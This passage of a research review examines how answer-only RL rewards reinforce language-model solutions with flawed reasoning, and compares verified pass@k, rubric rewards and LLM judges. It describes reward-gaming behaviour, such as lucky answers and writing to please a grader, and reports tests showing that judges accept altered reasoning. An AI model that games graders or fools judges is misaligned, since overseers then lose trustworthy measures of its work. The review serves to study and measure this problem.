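In practice, researchers estimate pass@k by drawing n attempts, counting the c that are right, and calculating the chance that a random k of the n include a right one:

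pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For verified pass@k, c counts only right answers with sound reasoning. If 4 of 64 attempts are right but only one of them has sound reasoning, pass@16 is 69% and verified pass@16 is 25%.

Wang and colleagues checked solutions by hand to see how much this matters for real models. They tried several ways of using extra attempts, including best-of-N, in which a reward model picks the most promising of N solutions. Accuracy generally rose with N, but the hand-checked figure stayed below the automatic one. The gap was largest for pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of the N solutions is correct. On AIME problems, pass@N scored much higher than best-of-N under automatic scoring, but its lead was much smaller after the hand check. Much of the improvement that seemed possible with a better reward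 model therefore depended on picking solutions with flawed reasoning, which a good reward model should not do.

The models were open Llama and Qwen versions from 2024, and none had learned to reason at length. The arithmetic applies to newer models too, but g may be lower for them.

### How training reinforces a lucky solution

One geometry problem asks for the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and x, y and z are not negative. Neither x + y nor z can exceed 4, so the region is a prism with a triangular base of area 8, a height of 4 and a volume of 32. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) prints a small model's solution that describes the region as a flat square. Two of the square's corners have negative coordinates, which the problem forbids. The model calculates the square's area as 256, multiplies it by an eighth without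 justification, and gets the correct answer of 32.

In a common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at one problem and a program rewards each. Suppose that it makes eight attempts at this one: a sound solution, the solution with the square, and six with wrong answers. Training then proceeds in four steps:

1. The program compares each final answer with the key and gives 1 to the two right attempts and 0 to the others.
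2. It subtracts the group's average reward, 0.25, from each reward.
3. It divides by the standard deviation, 0.43, which gives each right attempt an "advantage" of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
4. It adjusts the model to make the words of attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and the words of the others less likely.

The forbidden square gets the same advantage as the prism. Some versions of GRPO also divide by the length of each attempt, so if the lucky solution is shorter than the sound one, training reinforces each of its words more strongly.

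The same thing happens with multiple-choice questions. *ContextRL* (2026), a paper on training models that read images, describes a model that chose the right option in a question about two pairs of magnets. The model had mistaken two facing south poles for a north and a south pole, so it predicted attraction instead of repulsion. A reward based on the chosen option would have reinforced that mistake.

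Some developers instead have a model write many solutions, keep those with right answers and train on them, often for several rounds. If 400 of 1,000 solutions have right answers, and 120 of those have flawed reasoning, this filter removes the 600 with wrong answers but keeps all 120 flawed ones. It still helps, because the share of sound solutions rises from 28% to 70% (assuming that all the wrong answers had flawed reasoning). But checking the answers again can't raise that share further. Wang and colleagues argue that models trained this way may learn answers instead of methods, though they did not test this.

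Trainers can detect luck without grading the reasoning by checking whether the model can repeat its success. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) takes the first 90% of a successful attempt's working and has the model write new endings. If these often give wrong answers, the original attempt was probably lucky. Short successful attempts were the least certain. Many failed attempts were on the way to a right answer, and ordinary training would have discouraged their good steps. The test can't detect a flawed method that reliably gives the right answer.

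### Rewarding the reasoning

Mang and colleagues tested whether rewarding reasoning works better than rewarding only the final answer. They trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. One copy received a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. The other received a score from a small grader that used a separate rubric for each problem. All other settings were the same.

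On AIME 2024, verified pass@1024 was 26.7% for the model trained on answers and 62.6% for the one trained on rubrics. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference is about 11 problems. The gap between ordinary and verified pass@1024 was 31.2 points for the model trained on answers and 21.3 points for the one trained on rubrics, so even the better model reached the right answer without any sound solution on about a fifth of the problems.

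The kinds of flaw changed as well.

| Flaw in solutions with right answers | Trained on answers | Trained on rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump to the answer | 175 | 50 |
| Unchecked condition | 232 | 113 |
| Unproved assumption that happens to hold | 213 | 167 |
| Error that does not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Sudden jumps fell by 71%, while harmless errors became more common. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase in harmless errors to longer solutions, which have more steps where an error can occur. For most purposes the change is an improvement, because a sudden jump leaves the answer unsupported and a harmless error does not. A rubric that fails a solution for any false statement would understate the improvement.

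The main weakness of the experiment is that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the final results and also produced the rubrics and the small grader's training scores. The trained model may therefore have learned to write in a way that Gemini rates highly. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with those of people and found no sign of bias towards the rubric-trained model. That model also did better on all four benchmarks in ordinary pass@N, which is measured without judging the reasoning. The benefit is therefore unlikely to come only from Gemini's bias, although the exact size of the verified gain depends on Gemini's verdicts.

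It is less clear that the rubrics themselves caused the gain, because a strong grader might have been enough without them. Mang and colleagues did not train a model on scores that Gemini gave without a rubric, because this would have been too expensive.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found a similar benefit without a rubric for each problem. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on final answers, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its right answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. When they instead counted those answers as failures, accuracy improved more slowly at first but ended up higher. They argue that a weak model can rarely solve a hard problem with sound reasoning, so right answers with flawed reasoning help it early in training but harm it later.

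Their final method gives 1 for a sound solution, 0 for a right answer with flawed reasoning and −1 for a wrong answer. The table applies this rule to two groups of eight attempts.

| Attempts | Reward | Advantage if sound | Advantage if right but flawed | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 1 flawed, 6 wrong | Answer only | 1.73 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 sound, 1 flawed, 6 wrong | Ding and colleagues' rule | 2.33 | 0.90 | −0.54 |
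| 4 sound, 2 flawed, 2 wrong | Answer only | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 sound, 2 flawed, 2 wrong | Ding and colleagues' rule | 0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

While the model is weak, training still encourages flawed successes somewhat. Once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers, the group's average reward rises above 0 and training automatically starts to discourage flawed successes. The extra grading added less than 20% to the training time.

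Training against a reasoning grader can also produce text that satisfies the grader without being better reasoned, so it matters how much influence the grader has. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses a step scorer to choose which attempts a model trains on. As the researchers gave the scorer more influence by drawing more attempts and discarding more of them, accuracy on five benchmarks rose and then fell. When the scorer chose only among attempts with right answers, accuracy began to fall at a higher level of influence.

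### The case that outcome rewards already improve reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding final answers improves reasoning even though no one grades the reasoning itself. They were responding to Yang Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained on outcome rewards beat their base models at pass@1 but often lost at pass@K for large K (K means the same as N here). Yue and colleagues concluded that such training makes a model find its existing solutions more often but adds no new ones.

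Wen and colleagues reply that pass@K gives the base model credit for answers it reaches by luck. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, is a form of verified pass@K in which a language model judges the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on outcome rewards. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@K, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even with 1,024 attempts. The AIME 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended.

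(The name needs some care. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports a "CoT-Pass@1" that counts only whether the final answer is right.)

They also offer a mathematical argument. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound attempt gets the right answer, and β the chance that a flawed attempt does. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and the group of attempts is large, the average advantages under GRPO are

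- sound attempts: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
- flawed attempts: −p(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, sound attempts have a positive average advantage and flawed ones a negative average advantage, so training favours sound reasoning on average. For example, if p = 20%, α = 90% and β = 10%, the average advantage is 1.46 for sound attempts and −0.36 for flawed ones. The tenth of flawed attempts that reach the right answer by luck still get 1.69 each, while the other nine-tenths get −0.59 each.

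This is consistent with training reinforcing the forbidden square. Training rewards that one solution fully, but it discourages the same kind of reasoning wherever it gives a wrong answer. If such squares usually lead to wrong answers, the model should learn to avoid them.

The argument assumes that α is greater than β, which can be false for particular problems and methods. A model that has memorised an answer may be right more often when it states the answer directly than when it tries to derive it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that outcome rewards can reinforce bad reasoning in such cases.

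In the paper's own training run, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps. But after 180 steps, when the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, a substantial fraction of its solutions were still flawed. CoT-Pass@K also showed little benefit on two easier benchmarks and none on a third that contains many physics problems.

### Tests from 2026

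The comparison by Wen and colleagues relies on their judge, an 8-billion-parameter model. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested that judge and two larger ones on 720 solutions with right answers and on altered copies. The table shows the percentage each judge accepted.

| Change to the solution | 8B judge | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
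| None | 90 | 98 | 93 |
| One number in the middle altered, final answer still right | 92 | 98 | 93 |
| Only the final answer altered | 71 | 34 | 18 |
| Final answer altered wherever it appears | 62 | 54 | 25 |

The second row matters most, because CoT-Pass@K uses a judge only on solutions with right answers. The altered number had no measurable effect on any judge, and deleting the last quarter of the reasoning lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 points. In the last two rows, the larger judges accepted wrong answers more often when the reasoning agreed with them, which suggests that they missed these faults because they checked for agreement more than for valid steps.

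Later steps in a long solution may not use an altered number, and the researchers did not check by hand whether they did. The judges also did not accept everything. Qwen3.6 approved 61.6% of right answers from Qwen2.5 models, but 94.8% of those from newer models. The gap may reflect a difference in the quality of the reasoning or just in its style. Wen and colleagues' result is ambiguous in the same way, because training also changes a model's style.

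CoT-Pass@k also adds little to pass@k for newer models. With 64 attempts per problem, the average difference between the two was 19.7 points for the older models and 4.1 for the newer ones, none of which had more than 9 billion parameters. A newer model often reaches the right answer in dozens of its attempts at a problem, and the judge has to approve the reasoning in only one of them for the problem to count as solved.

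Chen, He and Zhao avoided that difficulty by having GPT-5-mini rate individual solutions with right answers. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on problems it initially solved less than 10% of the time, rewarding it for right final answers. On about a quarter of these problems, the model learned to answer reliably, and its reasoning improved. On another 30%, it sometimes earned a reward but never made real progress, and the reasoning behind its right answers stayed poor. Ensuring that each group of eight attempts included a right one did not help.

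In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model uses its written reasoning. To measure the reasoning's influence, they cut it off at successive points, forced an answer each time and measured how much that answer's probability changed. To measure how informative it was, they had GPT-4o-mini try to recover the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question. After outcome-reward training on 40 kinds of puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter model's reasoning had less influence on the answer in 19 of them and was less informative in 17. Where both scores ended up very low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well.

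Both scores rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Adding rewards for the two properties raised both scores without lowering accuracy. A little prior training on good worked solutions also raised both scores. Neither score measures whether the reasoning is valid, because a model can depend heavily on a false step and a reader can recover the model's answer from a bad argument.

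### How the findings fit together

Wen and colleagues compared outcome rewards against no reinforcement learning, while Mang and colleagues compared them against rubric rewards. Their findings are compatible, because outcome rewards could improve a model's reasoning and rubric rewards could improve it more.

The harder conflict is with Ding and colleagues, who found that the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. In the example with p = 20%, that share is 31%. If training raised p to 50% and left α and β alone, the share would fall to 10%. It would stay at 31% only if β rose to 40%, meaning the model had also become much better at reaching right answers by flawed methods. That is possible, since training rewards those methods whenever they produce a right answer. The two groups also used different models and judges, which could explain the disagreement even if training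 works the same way in both cases.

The results of Chen, He and Zhao suggest that the mix of training problems also matters. Reasoning improved on some problems and not on others in the same training run, so the average could rise or stay flat depending on how many of each kind the training set contained. However, their model was very small, and a language model did the grading.

A better test would use versions of one model saved before, during and after training on outcome rewards, and give every version problems published later. Human graders would read the solutions without knowing which version wrote them. The comparison should include only problems that every version answered correctly at least once, so that differences in difficulty do not distort the result. If a language model has to do most of the grading, Taşaltı and colleagues recommend first publishing how it responds to errors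 planted in solutions with right answers.
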